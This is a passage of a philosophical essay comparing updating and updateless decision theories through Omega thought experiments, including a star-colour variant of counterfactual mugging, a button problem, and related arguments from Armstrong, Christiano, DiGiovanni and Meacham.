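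Omega might also run more than one simulation. One commenter offered a mugging with a fair coin in which you pay $101 if it lands one way and get $100 if it lands the other and Omega predicts that you would have paid. People who pay lose 50 cents per game on average. Yet if Omega runs two simulations, and only when the coin lands on the winning side, you are a simulation with probability 2/3, and it seems you should pay because 2 × $100 is more than $101.

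The mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole $100. If Omega acts on one simulation picked at random, each has only a 50% chance of deciding the outcome, and paying is no longer worth it. In the star case, running a thousand simulations instead of one multiplies the odds that you are a simulation by a thousand, but each simulation has only a thousandth of the influence, so the odds in favour of (B) stay at 999 to 1.

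Choosing (B) is harder to justify if Omega saves humanity on tails only when all of its simulations choose (B). A causal decision theorist who expects the others to choose (A) will think that choosing (B) alone can't help on tails and would be disastrous if they are real. So they and all their copies choose (A). The proof that Cooper and colleagues build on doesn't rule this out, because the best policy may be one of several that a causal decision theorist could settle on.

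You might also reject this kind of counting. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, is moderately confident that he isn't simulated, because he thinks simulations are less likely to begin with and fit his evidence less well. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, thinks we probably are simulated, but denies that finding out that many simulations are being run must make this more likely. Either view could be a reason to give less weight to being simulated than the table does. But you would have to cut that weight by a factor of 999 to make (A) the better choice. Schwarz's reasons also seem weaker here, because you already know that somebody is predicting you, and an exact simulation would have the same evidence as you.

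You don't even have to be confident that Omega uses simulations. Let *c* be the probability that it predicts you by running a conscious copy. Then (B) is better for a causal decision theorist, on the thirder's way of counting, when

0.999 × *c* > 0.001,

or when *c* is above about 0.1%. So to choose (A), it isn't enough to think that Omega probably has some other method. You have to be more than 99.9% sure of it.

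A defender of (A) could argue that you can be sure you are not the prediction because Omega is honest. In the tails world, the simulated you hears that the coin landed heads, which is false. If Omega never lies to anyone conscious, including people it simulates, then the announcement proves that the coin landed heads, and the story as told rules out a conscious simulation. Omega could avoid the lie by saying "either you are my simulation or the coin landed heads", but then you would no longer know that (A) is safe.

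### Predicting without a copy

Fallenstein assumed that you would never exist as a conscious being if the coin had landed tails, so Omega has to predict your choice without running a conscious copy. Several readers of the 2014 post doubted this is possible. One said that l-zombies have to be run before they can do anything, and then they are no longer l-zombies.

Fallenstein replied that Omega could be fairly sure how Eliezer Yudkowsky would respond to the mugging just from his comments on LessWrong. The reader objected that a conscious Yudkowsky had written those comments. That is true, but he was only thinking about the mugging, and no conscious Yudkowsky had to face it.

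The reader then imagined someone who claims not to have a JavaScript interpreter, the software that runs programs written in that language. He says he only has a tool that works out what a program's output would be if somebody ran it. When the tool is asked to add two and two, he insists that it doesn't calculate the sum, only what the sum would have been. But this tool is an interpreter. By the same reasoning, if Omega works out your thoughts one after another, it is running your mind, whatever it calls this.

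The reader said that analysing a program becomes equivalent to running it "at some point". In *All of alexey's Comments + Replies*, alexey answered that Omega may not have to reach that point. Suppose you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200. You can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000 without access to its code or the computer it runs on. The reader said that you would be running your own model of the program. But a model that doubles numbers can be far simpler than the program, and a model of you could be too simple to be conscious.

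A prediction can be certain without being detailed. In another discussion, a commenter wrote a short program that does thousands of pointless calculations and then returns 42 regardless of their results. You can tell what it will return by reading only the last line. Another commenter observed that the less he knows about chess, the more certain he can be that a grandmaster will beat him. These predictions are easy because the details don't affect the result. But if you are torn between (A) and (B), the details of your thinking might decide which you choose.

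### Does a program that nobody runs have an output?

Some of Fallenstein's readers thought the problem was the idea of an output, not prediction. One argued that a decision procedure has an output even if we don't know what it is, just as pi has a googolth digit that nobody has calculated. Another replied that there is only something that *would* be the output if somebody ran the procedure, just as a calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9. Pi's properties also don't depend on whether anyone calculates them, whereas a program may be conscious only when it runs.

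There can be a fact about what you would choose on heads, and Omega can discover it, even if you never exist. Statisticians routinely ask how a field would have done with a different fertilizer, and their answers can be right or wrong even though nobody used that fertilizer. You can also read a program's code and see that it would launch nuclear missiles, without launching any. The pi comparison doesn't show that an unrun program makes a choice or has any experiences, but the case for (B) depends only on what the program would choose.

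Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with the prediction even if it isn't a simulation. If what counts as you depends only on behavior, and the prediction always matches your choice, then perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of you. The simulation argument would then work for any accurate predictor. But it is hard to believe you might be an unconscious calculation while you are looking at a star and feeling frightened.

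Stipulating that *Omega* never runs a conscious copy of you is not enough either. One commenter imagined a version of the mugging in which Omega doesn't use simulations, but your friend Bill, who can't affect Omega or the prize, makes a conscious copy of you if the coin lands on the winning side and has it hear the same request for money. When you hear the request, you can no longer be sure that the coin landed on the losing side. An evidential decision theorist who would otherwise have refused now has a reason to pay, because paying is evidence that there is a prize. A causal decision theorist still refuses, since paying either loses $100 or achieves nothing.

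It is strange that Bill's hobby matters, but it would matter in the same way in the star case. There, an evidential decision theorist who updates would switch from (A) to (B) if somebody in the tails world were going to make a conscious copy of you under an artificial sky. (A) and (B) remain in conflict only if the tails world contains no conscious copy of you, whoever makes it.

### Who is Omega predicting?

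Fallenstein's suggestion about past writings works in the plain case because you were alive before the toss, so Omega can read what you wrote. In the star case, if the coin landed tails, you were never born, and Omega would have to work out what you would have written in a history that never happened. If it works out that history in full, it will have to follow the thoughts of everyone in it, and then it is hard to explain why none of them is conscious.

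Omega could instead rely on more general facts about people. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes how an ordinary predictor might do this in Newcomb's problem. The example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. Some of these differences may go along with different habits of reasoning, so someone with church membership lists or library records might predict people's choices with 80% accuracy.

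That accuracy would be more than enough for Omega. Before the toss, humanity's chance of survival would be about 0.20 with (A) and 0.80 with (B). Yet Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor works like this. He compares it to a case where a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who enjoys smoking might as well smoke, since giving it up wouldn't remove the lesion. Likewise, your choice of boxes may reveal which group you belong to, but it doesn't affect what the predictor has already concluded about that group.

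Neal also thinks that almost perfect prediction is possible only by simulating people's thoughts, in which case a causal decision theorist should take one box. If he is right, a causal decision theorist in the star case should choose (B) when Omega is nearly perfect and (A) when it relies on categories. Fallenstein's argument requires an Omega that is nearly perfect without simulating anyone, which would then be impossible.

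Reasoning may be an exception. A teacher can predict that a careful pupil will get 408 for 17 × 24 by doing the multiplication herself, without imagining the pupil's thoughts. If you choose by working through an argument, Omega might work through the same argument and reach your conclusion without recreating your experience. Its prediction would then depend on the same reasoning as your choice, whereas a prediction based on church membership would stay the same even if you thought carefully and changed your mind.

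With an Omega like this, the conflict could remain, provided you were also more than 99.9% sure that it hadn't simulated you. But it would predict your choice only to the extent that you follow the argument. If you accept the argument for (B) but panic at the last moment and choose (A), Omega will have wrongly predicted (B). To foresee the panic, it would have to know how you in particular react to being asked to destroy humanity, which might require a simulation detailed enough to panic too.

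## Whether updating fails when a choice affects who exists

Besides the l-zombie argument, a problem with updating itself changed Fallenstein's mind. When Omega tosses a coin and tells you the result, updating at least gives an answer that looks sensible, since (A) saves everyone you know. But in 2014 Fallenstein described a game in which updating seems to give an absurd answer, and couldn't find a satisfactory general way of updating that avoided this. Fallenstein concluded that we should choose updatelessly, which means choosing (B) in the star case.

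### The button problem

Omega wakes you up and says that it kidnapped you and some friends in 2014, and that the year is now 2100. It hands you a box with a red button. Pressing the button costs you a dollar and does nothing else. (Fallenstein originally threatened you with something much worse, but agreed with a reader that a small loss would have made the same point.)

Omega explains that it would give you the button in only two cases:

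- humanity has flourished, and Omega predicted that you would press;
- humanity has wiped itself out, and Omega predicted that you wouldn't.

Otherwise, you would still have woken up in 2100, but without a button.

Pressing seems well worth a dollar, because Omega is almost always right. If you press, it almost certainly predicted that you would, and humanity has almost certainly flourished. If you don't press, you and your friends are almost certainly the last people alive.

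But pressing can't save anyone, because Omega's prediction affected only whether you got the button, not whether humanity survived. People who would press usually get the button when humanity has survived, and people who would not press usually get it when humanity has died out. Humanity's chances are the same for both groups, and the people who press sometimes lose a dollar.

One reader thought that anyone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem should also press the button, to be consistent. Another suggested asking what you would commit to before the story began. Committing to take only the opaque box leads the predictor to put $1 million in it, while committing to press changes only when you get the button and whether you lose a dollar.

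### Two ways to update

To see how updating leads to pressing, suppose humanity had an even chance of surviving and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time. Survival is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and pressing lowers the value of the outcome by 1.

| World | Prior | If you would press | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, Omega is right | 0.495 | Button, worth 999 | No button, worth 1,000 |
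| Humanity survived, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | No button, worth 1,000 | Button, worth 1,000 |
| Humanity died out, Omega is right | 0.495 | No button, worth 0 | Button, worth 0 |
| Humanity died out, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | Button, worth −1 | No button, worth 0 |

Fallenstein added one function, e(*w*, π), to Simple Updateless Decision Theory. It equals 1 if someone in your exact position exists in world *w* when you follow policy π, and 0 if nobody does. Here, being in your position means holding the button.

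The naive Bayesian rule takes each policy in turn, rules out the worlds where following it would leave nobody in your position, and averages over the rest. You choose the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(*w*) × e(*w*, π) × u(o(*w*, π)) ÷ Σ P(*w*) × e(*w*, π).

For the button, this gives

pressing: (0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × (−1)) ÷ 0.5 = 989,

refusing: (0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 10.

The pseudo-Bayesian rule doesn't rule anything out. It keeps the prior and gives zero utility to any world where nobody is in your position, as if you didn't care what happened there. This amounts to leaving out the division:

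pressing: 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × (−1) = 494.5,

refusing: 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 = 5.

An updateless agent counts all four worlds at full value:

pressing: 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5,

refusing: 0.495 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 500.

So both updating rules strongly favour pressing, while the updateless rule favours refusing by half a point. That half point is the one point lost by pressing, multiplied by the 50% chance of getting the button.

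The two updating rules agree because the chance of getting the button is 0.5 whatever you would do with it. The naive rule therefore divides both scores by the same number, which can't change their order. The two rules always agree in this way when your choice doesn't affect whether anyone is in your position.

If the odds of survival aren't even, the pseudo-Bayesian rule has another problem. Suppose humanity had a 90% chance of surviving. Someone who would press gets the button with probability 0.892, and someone who would refuse gets it with probability 0.108. Under the rule, pressing scores about 890 and refusing about 9. Now subtract 2,000 from the value of every outcome. This shouldn't change which choice is better, just as switching from Celsius to kelvin doesn't change which day is warmer. But worlds without a button still count as zero, so pressing now scores about −894 and refusing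 about −207, which makes refusing the better choice under the rule.

Fallenstein objected that ordinary updating doesn't involve a utility of not existing, so a rule that depends on that utility can't just be updating in another form.

### Not caring about worlds without you

You could instead defend the pseudo-Bayesian rule as a description of what you value. Fallenstein accepted that someone with those values should press, but thought almost nobody has them. You wake up in 2100 in all four worlds, so to give zero value to the worlds without a button, you would have to not care about someone who was exactly like you until Omega did or didn't hand over the box.

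Caring a little less about those worlds, as Dai proposed, doesn't help much. With the numbers above, you should still press the button unless you give them at least 99.9% of the weight you give your own. Drawing the boundary of "you" differently helps more. Someone who cares about every world in which they wake up will count all four worlds and refuse to press it. In the star case, the same person can still choose (A), because they don't exist under a purple star. So the button problem counts against an extremely narrow kind of self-concern, but not against the more ordinary kind that can also lead to (A).

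Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how closely this kind of value can imitate updating. Armstrong's approach is to make decisions without anthropic reasoning, that is, without drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist. In one example, a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines how many people are created. Heads creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal chances, and tails creates both. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

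Suppose Beauty cares only about herself and gives zero value to the world where only Snow White exists. Judged by the prior, a policy of buying at price *x* is worth

¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*

to her, so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. A thirder would pay the same, because a thirder thinks that tails has a probability of 2/3. But Beauty hasn't updated on anything.

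This works because buying the coupon doesn't affect who exists. Armstrong thinks this kind of selfishness is unstable because agents that can change how they define it will want to.

### From the button to the star

The failure in the button problem can't occur in the star case, because it depends on your choice affecting whether anyone is in your position. If the coin landed heads, you exist under an ordinary star whether you choose (A) or (B), and if it landed tails, you don't exist either way. The naive rule gives (A) a value of 1 and (B) a value of 0, and the pseudo-Bayesian rule gives them values of 1/1000 and 0.

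So Fallenstein has to argue indirectly, claiming that we should want one rule that works everywhere and that the updateless rule gives sensible answers in both ordinary problems and the button problem. The third and weakest claim is that no good rule for updating does the same.

Fallenstein mentioned a third way of updating, in which you rule out a world only if nobody would be in your position there whatever policy you followed. The table shows that each of the four worlds contains someone with a button under one policy or the other, so you keep all four and refuse the button. In the star case, you rule out the tails world and choose (A). This rule therefore gives a defender of (A) the answer they want in both cases.

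Fallenstein rejected this rule as ad hoc, partly because its recommendation could depend on which actions you consider. Suppose you could also whistle, which would doom humanity however the coin fell. Suppose too that if the coin had landed tails, a prankster would have made a conscious copy of you under an artificial sky, with all the experiences you are having now, if he had predicted that you would whistle. You would never whistle, but under the policy of whistling, someone in the tails world is in your position. The rule therefore has to keep that world, and it switches from (A) to (B). It is hard to see why an option you would never take should change the recommendation.

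There is a simpler way to update and refuse the button, which is to count only what your choice causes. Let *q* be your probability that humanity survived, given that you have the button. Then

pressing is worth 1,000*q* − 1,

refusing is worth 1,000*q*,

and refusing is better whatever *q* is. You might be almost sure that humanity is dead because you expect to refuse, but you won't think that pressing would bring anyone back. A causal decision theorist who updates will therefore refuse the button and choose (A) in the star case, provided that they can rule out being Omega's simulation.

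In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential theory divides the possibilities into states that are probabilistically independent of your acts, and causal theory divides them into states that are causally independent of your acts. Once you have the button, humanity's survival is still causally independent of whether you press it, but no longer probabilistically independent.

Suppose two coins are tossed, and a bell rings only if they land the same way up. Before you hear anything, you can't learn about one coin by looking at the other. Once the bell rings, seeing one is enough to know how the other landed, though neither affects the other. Getting the button is like hearing the bell, because it happens only when humanity's fate and Omega's prediction match in a certain way. Your choice therefore becomes evidence about humanity's fate.

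David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory tells people to manage the news, that is, to choose an act because it would be a good sign rather than because it would do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but don't think Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, shows this, since several other theories also tell you to take only the opaque box. The button is a clearer example, because those who press it give something up and get only good news in return.

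The 2010 argument also gives the right answer in Fallenstein's story. You lived until 2014 without a button, and if you had foreseen the game, you would have committed to refusing to press it. To make the button more like the star, suppose you have held it since birth and have always known the rules, so you never had a chance to commit beforehand. If you update, you will press the button if you choose evidentially but not if you choose causally. So even this version counts against (A) only for people who reach it by evidential reasoning.

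### Counting the same evidence twice

Christiano found a related mistake that doesn't require anyone's existence to depend on a choice. In his example, you are 50% sure of a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time outputs "true". Someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs you $1,000 if it is false. You are now 99% sure, so the bet is worth 99 cents minus $10, and you should refuse it.

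Now suppose the universe is so big that *N* people exactly like you are using calculators of the same kind on the same statement, and anyone whose calculator says "true" gets the same offer. You care about the total amount that all of you win. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* people see "true", and if it is false, 0.01*N* people do. They will all choose as you do, so an evidential decision theorist who has updated calculates

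0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = $0.88*N*

and accepts. Judged by the prior, accepting is worth

0.5 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = −$4.505*N*.

The first calculation uses the calculator's answer twice, once to make you more confident and again to count how many people saw that answer. Christiano concluded that evidential decision theorists shouldn't update before calculating expected utilities. If they use the prior, they will accept bets at exactly the odds that someone who is 99% sure should accept, because the number of people who saw the answer already reflects the evidence.

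A causal decision theorist can update and still refuse, because they count only their own winnings. Armstrong points out that this is part of a general pattern. An evidential decision theorist with a halfer's probabilities usually makes the same choices as a causal one with a thirder's, so you can't infer someone's probabilities from their choices alone.

In the star case, you can't count the evidence twice, because nobody in the tails world sees what you see. But if Christiano's remedy is right, an evidential decision theorist should use the prior here too and choose (B), at least if they care equally about everyone. Christiano was less sure about people with selfish values.

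One reader considered a more modest kind of updating that rules out only worlds where nobody has your evidence, but thought even this looked unnecessary. Under this rule, people see "true" whether or not the statement is true, so you keep both possibilities and refuse the bet. In the star case, you rule out the tails world and choose (A). But in the button case, the rule is the same as the naive one, so an evidential decision theorist who adopts it will press. Christiano suggested ruling out only the worlds where your decision has no effect. Ruling those out never changes what you choose, and you still keep the tails world, where Omega acts on its prediction of you.

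### Does it matter how the problem came about?

Armstrong also uses the prior, meaning the probabilities that an outsider who lives in none of the worlds would assign. In his theory, agents look for links between their decisions that come true if both agents believe them, such as "we will both choose the same". They then choose the option that is best according to the prior, given those links. Armstrong presents this as a version of updateless decision theory for problems about one's own existence. He claims only that following it has practical benefits, not that it is the ideal theory.

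The principle most relevant to the star case is that how a problem came about shouldn't matter. In some versions of Sleeping Beauty, nobody exists before the coin lands, so there is no earlier Beauty to commit the later ones to anything. Armstrong thinks they should choose as if there had been one, as long as the people, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. To make this plausible, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and that you offer to sell her those memories. It seems she shouldn't buy them, because they wouldn't help her decide.

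You can test the 2010 argument in the same way. Suppose you are committed to following it but have forgotten whether Omega tossed its coin a minute ago or a million years ago. By that argument, you should choose (B) if the toss was a minute ago and (A) if it was a million years ago, so you would give up almost anything to find out which it was. Yet in both cases the coin landed heads, (A) saves everyone and (B) kills everyone.

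This is a good reason to give the same answer in the plain case and the star case, but it doesn't support either answer over the other. A defender of (A) can say that you should choose (A) in both, because the coin landed heads and an outsider's probabilities are no longer relevant.

### In defence of updating

DiGiovanni comes close to this position in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), which argues that evidential decision theorists may update after all. DiGiovanni considers a pair of bets that together guarantee a loss. With round numbers, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so if she accepts every bet, she loses $2 either way.

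If Beauty counts like a thirder and expects to make the same choice each time she wakes, the second bet looks good to her:

⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × 2 × $6 ≈ $1.67.

DiGiovanni replies that if she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then on waking she should do what is best given what she now believes, and the two bets' combined loss is no reason to refuse a good one. DiGiovanni compares this with being "born into" a counterfactual mugging, where someone who would have committed to paying, had they been able to, may now refuse. In the star case, everyone is born into the problem, so the same reasoning gives (A).

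DiGiovanni also thinks it is odd to let your beliefs depend on your decision theory, or on how much you care about other people. Whether a coin landed heads has nothing to do with either. This is a good objection to anyone who tells you to stop believing the evidence because believing it leads to bad bets. It has less force against Fallenstein, who lets you believe that the coin landed heads and only tells you not to base your choice on that belief.

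DiGiovanni discusses XOR Blackmail, which has the same structure as the button case. An accurate predictor sends you a letter demanding money only if there has been no disaster and you will pay, or there has been a disaster and you won't. An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter pays. DiGiovanni accepts this because, if the predictor is perfect, it is logically impossible to get the letter, refuse to pay and find that there was no disaster. Likewise, if Omega is a perfect predictor, nobody who has the button could refuse to press it and find that humanity had survived.

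Fallenstein thought the correct answer to the button problem was clear. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that a strong feeling about what to do in a particular case isn't a reason to do it. Judging that an act is right means claiming that there are reasons for it, and those reasons have to be convincing in themselves. Fallenstein did offer one, which is that your choice has no influence on whether humanity survived. Most people will find that convincing, but someone who accepts evidential decision theory has already decided that an act can be worth choosing without influencing anything, so the button problem won't give them a new reason to change their mind.

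### Updating or managing the news?

People sympathetic to evidential decision theory are still arguing about which part is at fault. In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026), Finnveden calls the results of combining the theory with updating avoidable accounting errors, and thinks they could leave an agent worse off than a causal decision theorist. In one of his examples, you want to give as much money as possible to a charity. You can donate $10 now, or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, which you would then donate. You can also create copies of yourself cheaply.

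The ticket adds only $1 to the expected donation, so you should donate the $10. But suppose you plan to create 1,000 copies of yourself if you win, all with the same evidence you have now. If you update in proportion to how many people have that evidence, your chance of being in the winning world becomes

(0.01 × 1,001) ÷ (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

The expected donation now seems to be $91, so you buy the ticket. But the copies only make it more likely that someone with your evidence has won, without making winning itself any more likely.

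One reply agreed that this is a bad plan but blamed managing the news rather than updating. Another asked whether evidential decision theorists ever manage the news for reasons unrelated to updating. The button problem can't settle which is to blame, because you only make the mistake if you do both. If you use the prior, pressing isn't evidence of anything good, since humanity's chance of survival is 50% for both kinds of people. You also have no reason to press if you update but ignore what pressing merely indicates and doesn't cause. Fallenstein gave up updating, which leads to (B) in the star case, but someone who gives up managing the news instead can still choose (A).

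Giving up updating also has a drawback. Finnveden points out that people don't have a complete set of prior beliefs to go back to. They have to work out their prior by thinking, and then explain why it is safe to change their minds through that thinking but not in response to evidence. This problem is hard to see in the star case because Omega tells you the odds.

If the mistake is managing the news, as in the earlier reply, you could update and choose by asking what would have happened if your decision procedure had given a different answer. This is close to functional decision theory without the updatelessness. In the button problem, a different answer wouldn't have changed whether humanity survived, so you have no reason to press. To avoid accepting Christiano's bet, you would have to update only by ruling out worlds where nobody has your evidence, not in proportion to the number of people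 who have it. You would also need an account of what would have happened if a procedure had given a different answer, which nobody has fully worked out. If someone can supply one, you can take one box in Newcomb's problem, leave the button alone and still choose (A) under an ordinary star.

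## Whether choosers of (A) lose anything

The simplest argument for (B) is that humanity survives far more often if people choose it, so choosing (A) must be a mistake, whatever the theorists say. People who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem argue the same way when they ask those who take both, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

### Counting the survivors

Suppose 1,000 worlds each have their own Omega and coin. Each Omega predicts everyone correctly, and exactly one coin lands heads.

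| | Worlds where humanity survives, out of all 1,000 | Worlds where humanity survives, out of those where Omega asks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone would choose (A) | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 1 |
| Everyone would choose (B) | 999 of 1,000 | 0 of 1 |

Both counts are correct, and they would still differ with more worlds. Out of a million worlds, choosing (B) saves humanity in about 999,000, but everyone dies in each of the thousand or so where somebody actually makes that choice.

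*On Functional Decision Theory* finds the same ambiguity in the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. Among people who have received such a threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if you also count the threats that blackmailers never make because they expect a refusal. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should count those too. But she also has to consider where the agent will live. If somebody there punishes agents for following functional decision theory, she would be wise to build a different kind.

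In the star case, what the engineer would build also depends on when she lives. Before the toss, she would build a chooser of (B). If she lives under an ordinary star and wants the people around her to survive, she would build a chooser of (A).

Arguing that (B) does better on average assumes the answer, because the average includes 999 tails worlds, and the dispute is about whether those worlds should still count once you know the coin landed heads. A defender of (A) who counts only the people Omega asks also assumes the answer. Choosing a rule before you know which world you will be in is a good reason to count both sides of a coin that nobody has tossed, but a weaker one when you have always been able to see how the coin fell.

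The larger count also means something different in the star case. In the plain case, someone who would choose (B) is alive in the tails world because she would have chosen it, so people like her usually do survive. In the star case, she doesn't exist in the tails world. The survivors there have never chosen anything, and many of them might have picked (A) if Omega had asked. Humanity does better if people would choose (B), but those who actually choose it never benefit, so the larger count will move them only if they care about the strangers it includes.

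*On Functional Decision Theory* has another example in which the result depends on whether you count people who might never have existed. You are deciding whether to have children, and you are sure that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory tells you to have children. Among people who exist and face this choice, those who follow the theory have much worse lives than those who ignore it. They do better only if you also count the chance of never having existed, which nobody making the choice still faces.

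### Did you ever expect to do worse?

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, explains when it is fair to ask someone why they aren't rich. The question is embarrassing for an agent who can expect in advance that people who choose one way will end up richer, but who chooses the other way herself. A chooser of (A) in the plain case is in this position, because yesterday she thought humanity would be much safer if she were a chooser of (B), and today she chooses (A) anyway.

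Meacham also considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent has always known that the box that might have held $1 million is empty. She has therefore always expected to get nothing from taking that box alone and $1,000 from taking both. Meacham concludes that the question has no force against her. It also has no force against someone who grew up knowing what colour Alpha Centauri is and what that colour means, because she never expected (B) to save anyone.

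A defender of (B) could instead appeal to the coin's objective chances, since tails had a 999 in 1,000 chance whatever anybody believed. Meacham answers the same move in Newcomb's problem by considering whether the agent knows the chances. If she doesn't, the argument exploits her ignorance. If she does, her initial beliefs don't match the chances, so it is no surprise that she does badly when we judge her by them.

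This answer protects some choosers of (A) better than others. If a builder makes a machine certain of heads for no reason, the machine's beliefs are faulty because they don't match the chances. But someone who has looked at the star has evidence about how the toss came out, so they should no longer rely on the chances before the toss, just as someone who has watched a horse lose should no longer give it its starting odds.

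### Selling the same thing twice

Causal and evidential decision theorists would agree beforehand to pay in the mugging but refuse when the time comes, which LessWrong calls dynamic inconsistency.

In the plain case, a dealer could profit from this by selling you a device that forces you to choose (B), and later a key that switches it off. You would pay almost anything for the device before the coin is tossed, and almost anything for the key once it has landed heads. If you buy both, you have paid twice and are as free to choose (A) as you were at the start. Omega will also have foreseen that you would buy the key, so the device never improved humanity's chances.

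You can protect yourself from the dealer by thinking ahead. As DiGiovanni points out, you can refuse an offer that looks good at the time because you predict what you would do after accepting it. If you know that you would buy the key, you won't buy the device. You keep your money, but humanity's chance of survival before the toss is still only 1 in 1,000.

In the star case, you would never have bought the dealer's device, because you have always known that it would make you destroy humanity.

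This assumes you have always known what the star's colour meant. If you knew Omega's rules but not which result purple marked, you might have wanted the device until Omega explained, and the dealer could sell you the key afterwards. He could plan on this only if he already knew what the star meant, and a dealer who knows more than his customers can make money from almost anyone, so this doesn't show that the customers are irrational.

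DiGiovanni would excuse the chooser of (A) even in the plain case, based on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, your earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers with different evidence, so neither has been irrational if their two decisions add up to a loss. DiGiovanni complains that people use such losses to defend views about anthropic reasoning even when no earlier self would have wanted to bind the later one. The same complaint applies to using such losses to defend (B) in the star case, and you can agree with it even if you think a rational person should keep her plans.

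Some people who update do lose money in the actual world. Meacham describes an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. If you are going to win, winning $2 is better than winning $1, and if you are going to lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. So an evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose

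9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7

over the series, while someone who always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor and bets on the Yankees. The evidential bettor can watch her savings shrink from one series to the next, but no such loss ever reaches a chooser of (A) in the star case.

People who pay Omega are easier to exploit in one respect, because anyone can claim to be Omega. In the original mugging, a payer loses $100 to every impostor she believes. For each genuine request, she can expect one $10,000 prize from a toss that went the other way, so her policy is worthwhile if fewer than 99% of the requests she accepts are fraudulent. So far, however, every such request has been either imaginary or fraudulent. Fallenstein rules out this problem in the star case by making Omega honest.

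### Blaming the lack of a contract

In the plain case, you would have signed a binding contract to choose (B) if you could have. That might excuse a theory that tells you to choose (A) when you had no contract to sign. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended an excuse of this kind in 2004.

In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ a unit to her, the next ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave Eden, which costs her 10 units. One piece more or less can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she is always better off taking the piece in front of her. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could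 bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. Meacham generalizes this to the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves.

The principle excuses choosers of (A) in the plain case but not in the star case. Even if everyone could sign a binding contract from birth, those who have always known what the star meant would not sign. Meacham similarly notes that when the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts before the agent is born, a causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes, because no contract she signs can change the prediction. So a defender of (A) can't blame the lack of a contract. She has to say that nothing went wrong, because nobody who knew how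 the coin fell ever had reason to expect anything better.

Meacham rejects the principle and compares it to an excuse people have offered for causal decision theory. A man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. Whichever city he decides on, he will wish he had picked the other. If he could choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of living. But a man with such a coin is in a different and much better situation, and his success doesn't show how good the theory's advice is for a man without one. Meacham likewise thinks you can't defend a theory by saying that Eve would have been all right with more options.

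He does accept that we can't blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories can avoid these disasters, including one he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates each complete strategy *S*, which says what to do in every decision you could face, by

Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*).

Here iu(*w*) is the utility you initially gave to world *w*, and ic(*w* : *S*) is its probability by your initial beliefs, supposing you follow *S*. You then do what the best strategy requires now. You get the benefits of a contract without needing one.

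How it applies to a fact you have always known depends on what "initial beliefs" are and whether the colon stands for evidence or causation.

| Meaning of "initial beliefs" | Evidential version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| The first beliefs you ever had, which already include the star and its meaning | (A) | (A) |
| The beliefs you ought to have with no evidence at all | (B) | (A) |

Meacham finds the first meaning uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to give your first beliefs such authority, and he finds the second more attractive. Under the second meaning, the evidential version of his theory favours (B), assuming that having no evidence leaves you with the coin's original odds and no rival predictor. The causal version favours (A) under either meaning, because nothing you do now can cause Omega to have predicted (B) a million years ago.

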